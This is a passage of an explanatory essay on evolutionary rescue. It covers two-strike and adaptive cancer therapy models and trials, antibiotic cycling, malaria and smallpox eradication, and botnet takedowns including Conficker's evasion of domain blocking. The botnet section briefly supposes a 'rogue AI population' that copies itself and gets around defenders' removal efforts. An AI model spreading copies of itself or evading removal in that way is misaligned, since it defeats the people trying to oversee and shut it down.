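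Other collapses may come without the expected signals. In a model of a predator and its prey, *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (2013) raised the predator's death rate until the predator collapsed, but its numbers never became more variable beforehand. Young prey gave a warning in some versions of the model, but not when the same random environmental changes affected the whole system. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) models a species that is losing territory and finds that recovery gets faster as collapse approaches, the opposite of the usual pattern.

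Field data are often inconclusive too. The null result in *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* (2017) could mean that the birds were not near a tipping point or that the method missed it. According to the same paper, most published research finds little agreement between different warning signals, even though many are mathematically related.

*Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions* (2016) found in simulations that the speed of deterioration can significantly change how detectable most warning signals are. A large, abrupt change can push a population past its tipping point before any signal has time to develop.

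## Two-strike cancer therapy: preventing rescue on purpose

A tumour that shrinks under treatment, like a shrinking wild population, may be dying out or about to recover. Oncologists usually wait to find out which, continuing the first treatment until scans show the tumour growing again and then starting a different one. By then the tumour is large, and most of its cells descend from the few that resisted the first treatment.

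Gatenby, Zhang and Brown (2019), in *First Strike–Second Strike Strategies in Metastatic Cancer*, proposed changing treatments much earlier and combining ones that are effective but can't cure the patient on their own. In this approach, which oncologists call extinction therapy, the first strike makes the tumour smaller and less diverse. A different second strike follows immediately, while few cells survive and before anyone can see a relapse.

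The idea for two-strike therapy comes from extinctions that people have caused. *Novel evolutionary dynamics of small populations in breast cancer* describes two stages. First, a major disturbance, such as habitat loss or a new predator, reduces a large, widespread species to small, isolated groups, usually without eliminating it. Then chance events that the original population would have survived can wipe out those groups. *Therapeutic strategies based on evolutionary principles may improve patient outcomes*, from ecancer, explains that more of the same disturbance won't work because the remaining individuals are resistant to it. The second strike must therefore differ from the first, but it can usually be weaker.

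Doctors arrived at something similar by trial and error in acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, a blood cancer common in children. They give several drugs at once and change the combination repeatedly without waiting for a relapse. According to *Harnessing the extinction vortex against acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, fewer than 10% of patients achieved long-term remission or cure in 1962–1966, and more than 90% did in 2000–2017. This improvement is encouraging but doesn't test the theory, because better drugs arrived over the same decades and giving several at once slows resistance whether or not doctors also switch between combinations.

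### A model with four kinds of cell

Patil, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing evolutionary rescue in cancer using two-strike therapy*, developed the first analytical model of the strategy. It follows four kinds of cell:

- S cells are sensitive to both treatments.
- R1 cells resist only the first treatment.
- R2 cells resist only the second treatment.
- R1,2 cells resist both.

By default, the tumour starts with a million S cells, 100 R1 cells, 100 R2 cells and no R1,2 cells. S cells divide about once a day and resistant cells half as often. All cells die at a rate of 0.1 per day, and a treatment adds 2 per day to the death rate of any cell that doesn't resist it. Cells acquire resistance to each treatment at a rate of 2.5 per million per day.

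R1 cells multiply during the first treatment, and they are the usual cause of relapse. But the second treatment kills them, so they can't save the tumour by themselves. Only a line that can grow under the second treatment can do that, and Patil and colleagues count three sources of such lines:

- A is the expected number of R2 cells still alive when the treatment changes.
- B is the expected number of R1,2 lines that arise during the first treatment, mostly from R1 cells.
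- C is the expected number of lines that acquire the resistance they need after the change.

If p is the chance that one of these lines establishes, then

chance of extinction = exp(−p × (A + B + C))

This is the rescue formula from the yeast section, extended to two treatments.

### Too early and too late

The timing of the switch affects all three quantities. The longer the first treatment continues, the more R2 cells it kills, so A falls. Meanwhile, R1 cells multiply and have more chances to produce R1,2 cells, so B rises. C depends on how many cells remain to mutate, so it is smallest when the tumour is near its minimum size.

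The table uses a simplified version of the model, with the default values but without crowding. It also assumes that every resistant line establishes (p = 1), so the real chances of extinction would be somewhat higher.

| Day of the switch | Cells left | A | B | C | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111,000 | 4.4 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 1% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 0.22 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 78% |
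| 6.8 (low point) | 2,100 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 98% |
| 12 | 12,400 | Below 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 91% |
| 18 | 136,000 | Below 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 35% |
| 23 | 1 million | Below 0.001 | 6.3 | 1.6 | Below 0.1% |

On day 2, about four R2 cells are still alive, and any of them could rebuild the tumour. By day 23, the tumour is back to its original size and has probably produced several R1,2 lines, so starting the second treatment then is far too late. The best time to start it in this example is a few hours after the low point.

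The tumour is about the same size on day 4 as on day 12, but the later switch is more likely to succeed because almost no R2 cells are left by then. Patil and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their full model, and simulations with 100 runs for each switching size generally agreed with it. They conclude that doctors who can't time the switch exactly should usually switch late rather than early, but before the tumour becomes detectable again. If the tumour contains no R2 cells at the start, switching early is about as good as switching late.

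These results disagree with an earlier simulation model from Gatenby (2020), *Eradicating Metastatic Cancer and the Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics of Anthropocene Extinctions*. Patil and colleagues report that the best time for the second strike in that model was while the tumour was still shrinking. The model treats the second strike as a single event that instantly removes a fixed share of the cells (20% according to Patil and colleagues, 40% according to a later paper). It also includes a strong Allee effect, so a sufficiently small tumour shrinks even if all its cells are fully resistant to the first treatment. A small second strike at the right time can therefore push the tumour below the size from which it can recover.

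Patil and colleagues left out the Allee effect. In their model, a tumour of ten cells can regrow if one resists treatment, so the second strike has to last and is meant to leave no line of cells that can grow. Real tumours may well have an Allee effect, since cancer cells can depend on growth signals from their neighbours. If so, extinction therapy could work more often than Patil and colleagues predict.

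### How large a tumour can be

Switching treatments at the low point gives at least a 95% chance of extinction only if a tumour with the default values starts with about 7 million cells or fewer. Patil and colleagues calculate that a single treatment could achieve the same only in a tumour 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. But if the tumour starts with more than 100 million cells, two strikes have at most a 40% chance of eliminating it.

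This is a serious limit, because the tumours that doctors treat usually contain far more than a few million cells. The real limit may be higher, because the model starts with more resistant cells than Patil and colleagues would expect in a tumour of that size. They also expect a third or fourth strike to help with larger tumours. But they suggest that if resistant cells are abundant and grow well, controlling the tumour may be more realistic than trying to eliminate it.

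### Fifty simulated patients

Dabi, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction*, simulated tumours cell by cell. Each tumour grew from one cell to about a million before treatment began. In every cycle, each cell divides in two and, without treatment, 80% of cells survive. If a drug kills 75% of sensitive cells, a sensitive cell leaves an average of 2 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4 surviving offspring, while a resistant cell still leaves 1.6. Resistance does not reduce a cell's survival or division in this model.

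The researchers created 50 simulated patients with different mutation rates and drug strengths. They fixed each patient's history up to the second strike, then simulated what followed 100 times for each possible switching date to find the best date for that patient. No clinical trial could do this, because a real patient can receive only one schedule.

At one of the mutation rates tested, switching drugs at the tumour's low point came within 3% of the best possible result for about 70% of patients. In some of the other patients, cells resistant to the second drug were still alive at the low point, and switching then almost always failed. Continuing the first drug for one or more further cycles worked better, even though the tumour had already begun to regrow.

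Dabi and colleagues then grouped a larger set of simulations by how common resistance to the second drug was at the best time to switch.

| Share of cells resistant to the second drug | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| Up to 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| More than 1 in 1,000 | 0% |

The presence or absence of such cells predicted the outcome almost perfectly, and much better than tumour size did. In more than 97% of the simulated tumours that recovered, the resistant cells existed before the second drug was given.

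The first strike can remove these cells because they have no protection against it. In the example above, seven cycles reduce a million sensitive cells to about 1,600. If 100 cells resist the second drug, the same seven cycles reduce them to an average of 0.16, so there is a good chance none are left. Dabi and colleagues found that, with drugs of this strength, it was usually best to switch after seven to nine cycles.

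The contrast in the table is probably starker than it would be in real tumours, and Dabi and colleagues acknowledge that simulating small tumours may have exaggerated it. In a simulated tumour with 1,600 cells at its low point, a single resistant cell is already 1 in 1,600, so resistance can't be rarer than that without being absent. A tumour with a million cells at its low point could contain ten resistant cells, or 1 in 100,000, and its fate would depend much more on whether those cells established.

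Doctors also can't recognise the low point until after it has passed. In a separate group of simulated patients, the chance of extinction was above 90% if the second strike began when the tumour had regrown by 10%, and about 80% if it had regrown by 150%. This tolerance for delay is of limited use, because a tumour that has regrown by 150%, from 2,000 cells to 5,000, is still invisible on a scan.

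### Which treatment should come first

Dabi and colleagues found that the stronger drug should come first. At one mutation rate, two drugs that each killed 75% of sensitive cells per cycle had an 81% chance of eliminating the tumour if the switch came at the best time. When the first drug killed only 65%, the chance fell to 61%. When the second drug was weaker instead, the chance stayed at 81%. A weak first drug leaves more cells alive at the population's low point, so it is more likely that some of them resist the second drug.

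Patil and colleagues also found that extinction was most likely, at 99%, with two strong treatments and a perfectly timed switch. With a weak first treatment, the chance was at most 94%. But the weaker treatment had an advantage if doctors planned to switch once the tumour shrank to a chosen size, before its low point, because the tumour took longer to reach that size and more R2 cells had time to die. This advantage disappeared if resistance didn't reduce the cells' fitness and there were no R2 cells at the start, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

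### Resistance to both strikes

Extinction therapy depends on resistance to both treatments being extremely rare. *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Soyano, Brady-Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual calculation. If one cell in a million resists drug A and one in a million resists drug B, one in a trillion should resist both, so even a large tumour may contain no such cell.

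This only works if resistance to A is independent of resistance to B. A cell that pumps many kinds of drug out of itself can survive both with a single change, which is called cross-resistance. It multiplies during the first strike and survives the second, whatever the timing. Patil and colleagues assume that no cells resistant to both treatments (R1,2 cells) exist at the start, because extinction would otherwise be very unlikely.

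Cross-resistance can also be partial, and Dabi and colleagues tested whether it is then better to give the drugs in sequence or together. In one comparison, each drug killed 80% of sensitive cells when given alone, or 40% when given at half the dose with the other. Their formula gives the average number of surviving offspring that a cross-resistant cell leaves per cycle, based on the strength of its cross-resistance, which ranges from 0 (no protection) to 1 (full protection against both drugs).

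| Strength of cross-resistance | Both drugs together | One drug at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 0.7 | 1.24 | 1.22 |

At a strength of 0.5, cross-resistant cells can barely sustain themselves against the combination, and they cannot sustain themselves against either drug at full strength. The chance of extinction was 10% with the combination and 63% with a well-timed sequence. At 0.7, these cells grow under both treatments.

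Without cross-resistance, two drugs that each killed 45% of sensitive cells eliminated more tumours when given together than two drugs that each killed 90% did when given in sequence, even with the best timing. A cell had to resist both drugs at once to survive the combination, so it had no chance to acquire one kind of resistance before it needed the other. The case for two strikes is therefore strongest when patients can't tolerate both drugs together, or when partial cross-resistance is common. Patil and colleagues left side effects out of their model, so it can't show how often patients could tolerate either plan.

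### Turning resistance into a weakness

Resistance to one drug sometimes makes a cell more sensitive to another. This is called collateral sensitivity, and biologists have found it in many species of bacteria. *Optimization of sequential therapies to maximize extinction of resistant bacteria* (Molina-Hernández, Cuesta and colleagues, 2026) models whether doctors could use it to clear an infection by repeatedly switching between two antibiotics.

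The doses in their main example are too low to kill the bacteria, and each antibiotic only halves the division rate of sensitive cells. The infection can hold about 100 bacteria without antibiotics, so sensitive bacteria settle at about 50 under either drug. Bacteria that resist the current drug can reach 100. But when the drug changes, their resistance cuts their division rate to a fortieth of normal, and the infection can then sustain only two or three of them.

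Rapid switching fails in this model because the resistant bacteria need time to take over. Until then, most of the population is still sensitive, and sensitive bacteria can survive both drugs at these doses. The chance of extinction per switch was close to zero for periods shorter than about 20 time units, where one unit is roughly the time an unhindered cell takes to divide. Beyond that, the chance rose with the length of the period.

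In the cancer models, the first strike has to remove cells that resist the second. With these bacteria, it also has to remove the sensitive cells, by letting resistant ones outcompete them. When there were 95 bacteria resistant to the current drug and two sensitive ones, the chance of extinction after a switch was about 55%. Adding a single bacterium that resisted both drugs reduced that chance to about 26%.

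If each switch has a chance q of eliminating the infection, the chance after n switches is roughly

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 30%, one switch succeeds 30% of the time, three succeed 66% of the time and five succeed 83% of the time. But a longer treatment also gives the bacteria more time to acquire resistance to both drugs. Molina-Hernández and colleagues looked for schedules where it was impossible to improve the chance of extinction without making double resistance more common among the infections that survived. Switching about every 42 time units was the most reliable choice. They fitted a curve to these best schedules, which gives the following values:

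| Infections eliminated | Survivors with doubly resistant bacteria | All infections that end up doubly resistant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 84% | 8% |

The trade-off looks less severe in the last column. More aggressive schedules fail in fewer patients, although they leave those patients with a worse infection. A doctor concerned with one patient's overall risk might therefore prefer the schedule that eliminates 90%, but would still need a plan in case it fails.

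Extinction in the model depends on very strong collateral sensitivity. When the researchers weakened it so that the handicap cut the division rate to 15% of normal instead of 2.5%, extinction became almost impossible at these doses. They also used populations of around 100 bacteria and a mutation rate of one in a thousand, so the exact schedule shouldn't be applied to a real infection. They suggest testing the idea on *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* with ciprofloxacin and tobramycin, because it reliably shows collateral sensitivity to the pair and rarely resists both.

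### Trials in patients

All these predictions about timing come from equations and simulations. Patil, Dabi, Molina-Hernández and their colleagues didn't test them on cell cultures, animals or patients. The two cancer models agree about the low point, but they share many assumptions, so their agreement is only weak evidence that real tumours behave this way.

Several clinical trials of extinction therapy are under way or in preparation. All involve cancers that have spread, which are usually the hardest to cure.

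| Cancer | Treatments in sequence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rhabdomyosarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer | Conventional chemotherapy drugs | Recruiting since 2020, expected to end in 2026 |
| Prostate | Hormone treatments, then the chemotherapy drug docetaxel | Expected to run from 2022 to 2027 |
| Breast (hormone-positive, HER2-negative) | Chemotherapy, drugs attached to antibodies, then another chemotherapy drug | Enrolling patients |
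| Ewing's sarcoma, a bone and soft-tissue cancer | Sequential strikes at several hospitals | Under way |
| Breast (HER2-positive) | Sequential treatment intended to cure | In development |

Soyano and colleagues' September 2026 review calls these trials exploratory and gives no results from them. It states that there is no clinical evidence for extinction therapy in breast cancer.

The review does compare another breast cancer trial, SERENA-6, to a first and second strike. Doctors monitored patients' blood for tumour DNA with mutations in ESR1, a gene involved in resistance to hormone treatment. When they found such a mutation before scans showed any growth, they switched one of the drugs for some patients. After two years, 29.7% of the patients who switched were alive without progression, compared with 5.4% of those who didn't. This is good evidence that switching before a visible relapse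 can delay progression. But the doctors switched because resistant cells had already multiplied enough to detect, and the result doesn't show that any tumour died out.

Blood tests could still help doctors time a second strike. Tumour DNA in the blood can reveal progression about three to six months before scans do, and in prostate cancer doctors can track a protein called PSA. Patil and colleagues also suggest predicting a tumour's low point from how fast it shrinks at first. Without such a method, a failed trial would be hard to interpret, because the second strike might have come at the wrong time. Some patients may also refuse to change a treatment that still seems to be working.

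## Prostate cancer, malaria and smallpox: containment or eradication

Two-strike therapy is meant to remove every cancer cell. If that is unlikely to work, doctors can instead use just enough treatment to hold the tumour at a size the patient can live with. Health officials face a similar choice between eradicating a disease and containing it.

A failed eradication attempt can leave a population harder to control than the original. The survivors resist the treatment, and competitive release lets them multiply faster than before.

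### Stopping a drug while it still works

In adaptive therapy, doctors adjust treatment to how each patient's tumour responds, and deliberately keep some drug-sensitive cells alive. The first trial, at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, enrolled men with metastatic prostate cancer that kept growing despite treatment to suppress testosterone. *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017) describes the dosing rule. Each man took abiraterone, a drug that blocks testosterone production, until his PSA level had fallen by more than half. He then stopped, and restarted only when his PSA returned to its original level. Each cycle lasted from three months to more than a year.

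The researchers expected resistant cells to be at a disadvantage without the drug, so that sensitive cells would outgrow them during each break. Scans had shown progression in only one of the first 11 patients, compared with 14 of 16 patients who took abiraterone continuously. The 11 men had used 47% of the standard dose on average.

A longer follow-up by Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, included 17 adaptive patients.

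| | Adaptive treatment (17 men) | Continuous treatment (16 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to progression | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Still alive at the time of the report | 7 | 0 |
| Average share of trial time off abiraterone | 46% | 0% |

Four of the men were still cycling on and off abiraterone after 53 to 70 months. Simulations suggested that some of the others would have lived longer if they had stopped the drug promptly each time their PSA halved.

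### Doubts about the comparison

The researchers found the comparison group by searching hospital records for men who met the trial's entry requirements but took abiraterone continuously, mostly by choice. Assignment was therefore not random, and men who agree to an experimental schedule may differ from those who decline it in ways that affect survival.

In *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, Mistry (2021) criticised the 2017 paper on the first results for not reporting several blood measurements that predict how well patients do on abiraterone. Mistry also objected that the paper compared 11 men who had already responded to the drug with 546 patients from an earlier trial who had not yet taken it when they enrolled. Mistry concluded that patients should stay on continuous treatment until a randomised trial showed otherwise.

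Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) accepted in *Response to Mistry* that the comparison groups were imperfect. They showed that the two Moffitt groups had similar PSA levels, tumour grades and sites of spread. But in the continuous group, the hospital had not routinely measured lactate dehydrogenase, one of the markers Mistry had named. The team had planned a randomised trial but dropped it when doctors began prescribing abiraterone earlier in the disease.

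The definition of progression may also have favoured adaptive treatment. If a scan showed growth while a man was off abiraterone, he restarted it and could return to cycling. Only growth during treatment ended his participation. Men in the other group were always on treatment, so any growth counted as progression. The definition doesn't affect the survival figures, but those are imprecise. The adaptive group's estimated risk of death was 41% of the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% to 83%.

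An older randomised trial, SWOG 9346, is less encouraging. It compared continuous and intermittent hormone treatment in men whose cancer still responded to testosterone suppression. The trial could not establish that intermittent treatment was as good, and median survival was seven months longer with continuous treatment. *A Phase 1b Adaptive Androgen Deprivation Therapy Trial* (Zhang, Gallaher and colleagues, 2022) argues, based on simulations, that SWOG 9346's first seven months of uninterrupted treatment had already killed nearly all the sensitive cells, which fits the theory.

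Their own trial at this earlier stage of the disease limited the initial combined treatment to 12 weeks. After a median follow-up of 26 months, 2 of 16 men had progressed on scans, both at 28 months. The trial had no comparison group. The median PSA also fell by about 99%, from 8.5 to 0.09, so the shorter treatment may not have preserved many sensitive cells either. However, PSA is an uncertain measure of how many cells survived, because cells also produce less of it when testosterone is low.

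A randomised trial comparing adaptive with continuous treatment has started. According to Icon Cancer Centre's *ANZadapt*, it will include 168 men taking abiraterone or a similar drug, enzalutamide. *ANZadapt* from ANZUP, the Australian and New Zealand group leading the trial, lists it as in follow-up and gives no results.

Another recent trial, A-DREAM, tested a single pause in treatment. CancerNetwork's *ADT/ARPI Suspension Displays Feasibility in Responders With Metastatic HSPC* (2026) reports that 45 of 78 men who had responded well were still off treatment 18 months later. Long breaks are feasible for some patients, but the trial did not test whether repeated cycling delays resistance.

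Two trials are testing adaptive therapy in breast cancer. Soyano and colleagues caution that competitive release is still only a hypothesis in this cancer, and they expect patients with fast-growing disease to be poor candidates.

### When containment lasts longer

Viossat and Noble (2021), in *A theoretical analysis of tumour containment*, worked out when containment should delay progression longer than aggressive treatment. They assume that fully resistant cells are already present, that a larger sensitive population slows the resistant cells' growth, and that new mutations after treatment starts are rare enough to ignore. Under these assumptions, the best way to delay growth beyond the starting size is to hold the tumour at that size for as long as any sensitive cells remain. Killing all the sensitive cells at the start is the worst of the treatments that eventually eliminate them. This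 holds even if resistant cells are as fit as untreated sensitive cells, because the two still compete for food and space.

In their main example, each resistant cell multiplies at the rate

growth rate = ρ × ln(K / N)

Here N is the tumour's current size, K is the size at which it would stop growing, and ρ sets the overall pace. Containment keeps N at its starting value, N₀, so the resistant cells multiply at a constant, fairly low rate until they make up the whole tumour. If a drug kills every sensitive cell at once, N falls to the number of resistant cells, R₀, and their growth rate jumps. Containment then delays progression for longer by a factor of

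x / ln(1 + x), where x = ln(N₀ / R₀) / ln(K / N₀)

If the tumour starts at 1% of its maximum size and one cell in 10,000 is resistant, x is 2 and containment controls the tumour for 1.8 times as long as aggressive treatment. If one cell in 100 is resistant, it does so for only 1.4 times as long. Containment has a larger advantage when resistance is rare because aggressive treatment then shrinks the tumour further, which gives the resistant cells more room to grow.

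Real drugs have a maximum safe dose, so Viossat and Noble also simulated more practical treatments. The table shows how many days the tumour takes to pass each of three sizes.

| Treatment | Larger than at the start | Larger than the patient can tolerate | Lethal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77 | 226 |
| Maximum dose throughout | 236 | 314 | 463 |
| On and off, between half the starting size and the full size | 317 | 398 | 547 |
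| Held at the starting size | 318 | 418 | 568 |
| Held at the largest tolerable size | 0 | 580 | 767 |

The on-and-off schedule resembles the rule in the Moffitt trial, and it does almost as well as continuously adjusting the dose. Holding the tumour at the largest tolerable size gives the longest survival, but only if doctors know what that size is, because overestimating it could kill the patient.

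The benefit depends heavily on how strongly the cells compete, and this example assumes strong competition. Viossat and Noble note that models with weaker competition predict smaller gains, possibly much smaller, and that researchers still know little about competition inside real tumours.

### When sensitive cells make matters worse

Sensitive cells hold resistant cells back, but they can also mutate and become resistant themselves. In 2011, Andrew Read, Troy Day and Silvie Huijben argued that doctors had concentrated on the second effect and neglected the first. They accepted that aggressive treatment is sometimes best but objected to making it an automatic rule. In *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens* (2013), Huijben, Bell and colleagues call for experiments because theory alone can't determine which effect is stronger in a particular disease.

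Hansen, Woods and Read (2017), in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, calculated the point at which the two effects cancel out. If resistance has no cost, the threshold is

threshold = ε × (M − P)

- ε is the share of a sensitive cell's offspring that become resistant.
- M is the population size at which crowding would stop all replication.
- P is the largest population the patient can tolerate.

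If M is 10 billion bacteria, P is 1 billion, and one birth in 10 million produces a resistant mutant, the threshold is 900 resistant bacteria. If the patient has more than that when doctors choose a strategy, containment will delay treatment failure longer than aggressive treatment would. If there are fewer, sensitive bacteria initially add to the resistant population faster than they suppress it. Containment may still prove better later, once resistant bacteria are common, but the fewer there are at the start, the more likely aggressive treatment is to be better. If there are none, removing the sensitive bacteria quickly enough cures the infection.

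The tolerable burden also matters. A patient who can tolerate only a very small population can't keep enough sensitive cells to create useful competition.

Slower growth of resistant bacteria doesn't always strengthen the case for containment. If they replicate half as fast, the threshold in the example doubles to 1,800, because competition has less resistant growth to suppress while sensitive bacteria produce as many mutants as before. Hansen and colleagues found that containment could more than double the time to treatment failure in some cases but shorten it in others. Their analysis covers patients who can't be given drug combinations. When a combination can reliably prevent resistance, there is much less reason to leave sensitive cells alive.

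### The malaria campaign of 1955–1969

In 1955, the World Health Organization (WHO) began a campaign to eradicate malaria, although it left out most of tropical Africa. Teams sprayed the inside walls of houses with the insecticide DDT, which killed mosquitoes that rested there after biting someone. If spraying stopped transmission for about three years, most existing infections would clear, and health workers could treat the rest with drugs such as chloroquine.

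Mosquitoes in Greece had evolved resistance to DDT by the early 1950s. Supporters of eradication treated this as a reason to hurry, hoping to finish before resistance spread. In terms of the rescue formula, they wanted to reduce the number of births in which a rescuing mutation could occur. But spraying had to continue for years over huge areas, and both the mosquitoes and the parasites inside people were large populations that could adapt. DDT resistance spread in many countries, and by about 1960, chloroquine-resistant parasites had appeared in Southeast Asia and South America.

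In 1969, WHO gave up the goal of eradicating malaria worldwide within a fixed period. By then the disease had disappeared from much of Europe and some other places, so the campaign had lasting benefits even though it missed its goal.

Resistance contributed to the failure to eradicate malaria but wasn't the only cause. Sri Lanka recorded just 17 cases in 1963, down from millions a year in the 1940s. It then stopped most of its spraying, and by the end of the decade it had more than half a million cases a year. The resurgence was well under way before health workers confirmed DDT resistance in the main local mosquito. Their failure to find the last infections was a more immediate problem. People can carry malaria without symptoms, and some species of the parasite lie dormant in the liver for months. Governments and donors became less willing to pay for searches as the disease became rare.

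A population that has had little malaria for years also loses much of its partial immunity. A resurgence can therefore do more harm than the same number of infections did before, even if every parasite is still sensitive to drugs.

### Why smallpox did not recover

WHO intensified its campaign against smallpox in 1967, when the disease still infected more than ten million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

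Smallpox was much easier to find than malaria. Nearly everyone infected developed a distinctive rash, people rarely passed on the virus before they had symptoms, and survivors did not become long-term carriers. Health workers could therefore isolate each patient and vaccinate the people around them, and the vaccine often worked even a few days after exposure. If this reduced the average number of new infections per case to 0.5, then 1,000 cases would lead to only about 1,000 more before the virus died out.

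The smallpox virus had no animal reservoir either, so it had no refuge (in the sense used in the section on connected yeast populations) beyond the vaccinators' reach. An earlier campaign against yellow fever had failed partly because that virus also lives in monkeys, which can reinfect people after a city has eliminated the disease.

It was also hard for smallpox to evolve resistance to the vaccine. The vaccine contained a related live virus, which trained the immune system to recognise many parts of the smallpox virus. Escaping that immunity would probably have required several mutations together, unlike resistance to a typical insecticide. One dose protected people for years, so the pressure on the virus continued between vaccinators' visits. People whose immunity had weakened since vaccination might have allowed partly resistant variants to survive and evolve further, but no vaccine-resistant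 strain is known to have spread.

### Comparing expected harm

The choice between eradication and containment depends on how likely rescue is and how much harm each outcome would cause. Suppose that over ten years, a contained population causes 2 units of harm per year, while an uncontrolled resistant one causes 10. An eradication attempt costs 5 units. If it succeeds, there is no further harm. If it fails, there are two quiet years before the resistant population returns and causes 80 units over the remaining eight. The expected harm is then

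eradication attempt = 5 + 80 × chance of rescue

Containment causes 20 units if it works throughout. But the contained population might evolve resistance and escape control. If it does so after five years, the total is 60, so the expected harm is

containment = 20 + 40 × chance of escape

| Chance that the contained population escapes | Expected harm of containment | Eradication is better if the chance of rescue is below |
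|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 19% |
| 25% | 30 | 31% |
| 50% | 40 | 44% |
| 100% | 60 | 69% |

In this example, an eradication attempt with even a 25% chance of rescue is not worth making if containment is safe, but is clearly worth making if containment is certain to fail within five years.

A contained population can have many more chances to adapt than a declining one. In the yeast section's example, a million individuals declining by 10% per generation had about a 10% chance of rescue by a new mutation. If the population is held at a million instead, it produces as many new mutants in ten generations as it would during the whole decline. After 100 generations, the chance that a resistant line has established is about 63%, assuming that each resistant mutant is as likely to establish a line as in the declining population. Strong competition from sensitive individuals would lower that figure,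 which is why adaptive therapy tries to preserve that competition.

The cost of removing the last few members matters most over short periods. With safe containment, raising the cost of the attempt from 5 to 15 units lowers the highest acceptable chance of rescue from 19% to 6% over ten years. Over 50 years, the same increase lowers it only from 20% to 18%, because the yearly harm from containment adds up. Searching remote villages for the last smallpox cases was expensive per case, but countries could stop routine vaccination once the virus was gone. A country with almost no malaria cases left still had to pay for surveillance, because infected travellers could bring the parasite back.

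## Botnets after takedowns: recovery by redesign

A botnet is a group of computers that criminals have infected with malicious software (malware) and control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. The operators use it to send spam, steal passwords or overload websites, or they sell access to other criminals. Police and technology companies have tried to eradicate many botnets, and some have come back.

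These attempts are the closest digital precedent for what might happen to a rogue AI population. A botnet consists of many copies, defenders remove them, and later versions often get around the defenders' methods. Its absolute fitness is the average number of new infections each infected machine causes before someone cleans it. Botnets differ from yeast or tumours mainly in that people design the new variants, and the copies themselves don't mutate in any useful way.

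In *Conficker Summary and Review*, Piscitello (2010) explains that a botnet keeps working as long as its computers stay infected and can reach the operators' servers. Defenders can clean the machines, cut the connection, arrest the operators or seize their money. Takedowns often start with the connection, because there are far fewer servers than infected machines.

Cutting a botnet off from its control servers leaves the machines infected. In late 2008, the spam botnet Srizbi lost its control servers, and the security company FireEye registered the domain names that the infected machines would try next. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) reports that this worked for about two weeks. FireEye then ran short of funds, and Srizbi's authors regained control without having to infect the machines again.

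### Conficker: from 250 domain names to 50,000

Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads across networks by itself. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed four weeks before the worm appeared, but many computer owners hadn't installed the fix.

Every day, all machines infected with Conficker generated the same new list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them. Conficker's creators could register any of these names in advance and leave instructions there. Researchers worked out how the program generated its list, and in early 2009 an alliance called the Conficker Working Group began registering or blocking every name before the creators could use it, but the creators kept releasing new versions.

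| Version | First seen | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | Contacted 250 domain names a day |
| B | 29 December 2008 | Also spread through USB drives and weak passwords |
| B++ | Mid-February 2009 | Could receive updates without a domain name |
| C | Around the end of February 2009 | Chose from 50,000 names a day, and infected machines could update one another |
| E | 7 April 2009 | Installed spam software and fake antivirus software |

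Microsoft announced the alliance on 12 February, and researchers had identified B++ by 20 February. Its authors may have started work earlier, since some blocking was already under way. Even so, this was much faster than waiting for a useful mutation, because they could see what the defenders were doing and write a program to get around it.

Defenders had to block every domain name, because the botnet's authors needed only one to reach their machines. If defenders missed one name in 10,000, they would miss one about every 40 days with 250 names a day, and about five every day with 50,000. But the longer list also limited the authors' reach. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so any one name would reach only about 1% of the machines on a given day.

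Piscitello concludes that this kind of blocking does not scale. Version C's domain names were spread over about 110 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .de). National registries ran many of these, and some registries would not act without a court order. Small blocking errors in March let the malware's authors update nearly a million machines to version C.

### Millions of machines, but no new versions

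The Working Group cut most of the infected machines off from Conficker's authors but did not clean them. A year after Conficker first appeared, versions A and B were still on an estimated 5 to 13 million computers. Version C got around the domain blocking but still shrank, from over a million internet addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December.

These counts are rough because researchers counted IP addresses instead of machines. If a home computer gets a new address every day, it can appear seven times in a weekly count. If a company has 1,000 infected computers behind one shared address, they appear as one. Computerwoche's *Conficker group says worm 4.6 million strong* reports that the Working Group acknowledged both problems with its 4.6 million figure. Another estimate from early 2009 was 15 million.

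Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used hourly averages to reduce the double counting and followed Conficker in 62 countries until 2014. Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, long after the botnet's creators had lost control of most of it. Infections then fell by a median of 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. Countries with national clean-up programmes did no better than others. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

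Conficker never returned, even though millions of copies survived. Blocking domain names can't fully explain this, because machines with version C could update one another without them. Conficker's creators may have stopped because of the publicity and a $250,000 reward for information leading to their arrest. They may also have already made enough money. According to Asghari and colleagues, nearly a million people bought the fake antivirus software that Conficker installed, at $50 to $100 each. In 2011, police in several countries arrested people associated with that scheme, but by then the creators had released no new version for about two years.

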